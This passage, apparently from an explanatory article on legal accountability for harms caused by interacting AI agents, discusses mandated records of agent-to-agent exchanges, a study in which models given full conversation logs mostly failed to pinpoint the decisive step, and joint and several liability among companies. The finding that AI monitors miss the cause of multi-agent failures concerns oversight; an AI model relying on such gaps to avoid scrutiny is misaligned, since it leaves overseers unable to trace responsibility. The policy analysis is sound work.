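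She wants lawmakers to require records that make it possible to trace what passed between the agents. Such records are necessary, but the models that Zhang and colleagues tested had the complete conversation and still usually failed to find the decisive step. Hammond and colleagues suggest that joint and several liability could help where it is at least clear which company answers for each agent. Under that rule, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of the responsible companies. The companies then have to settle among themselves how much each pays.
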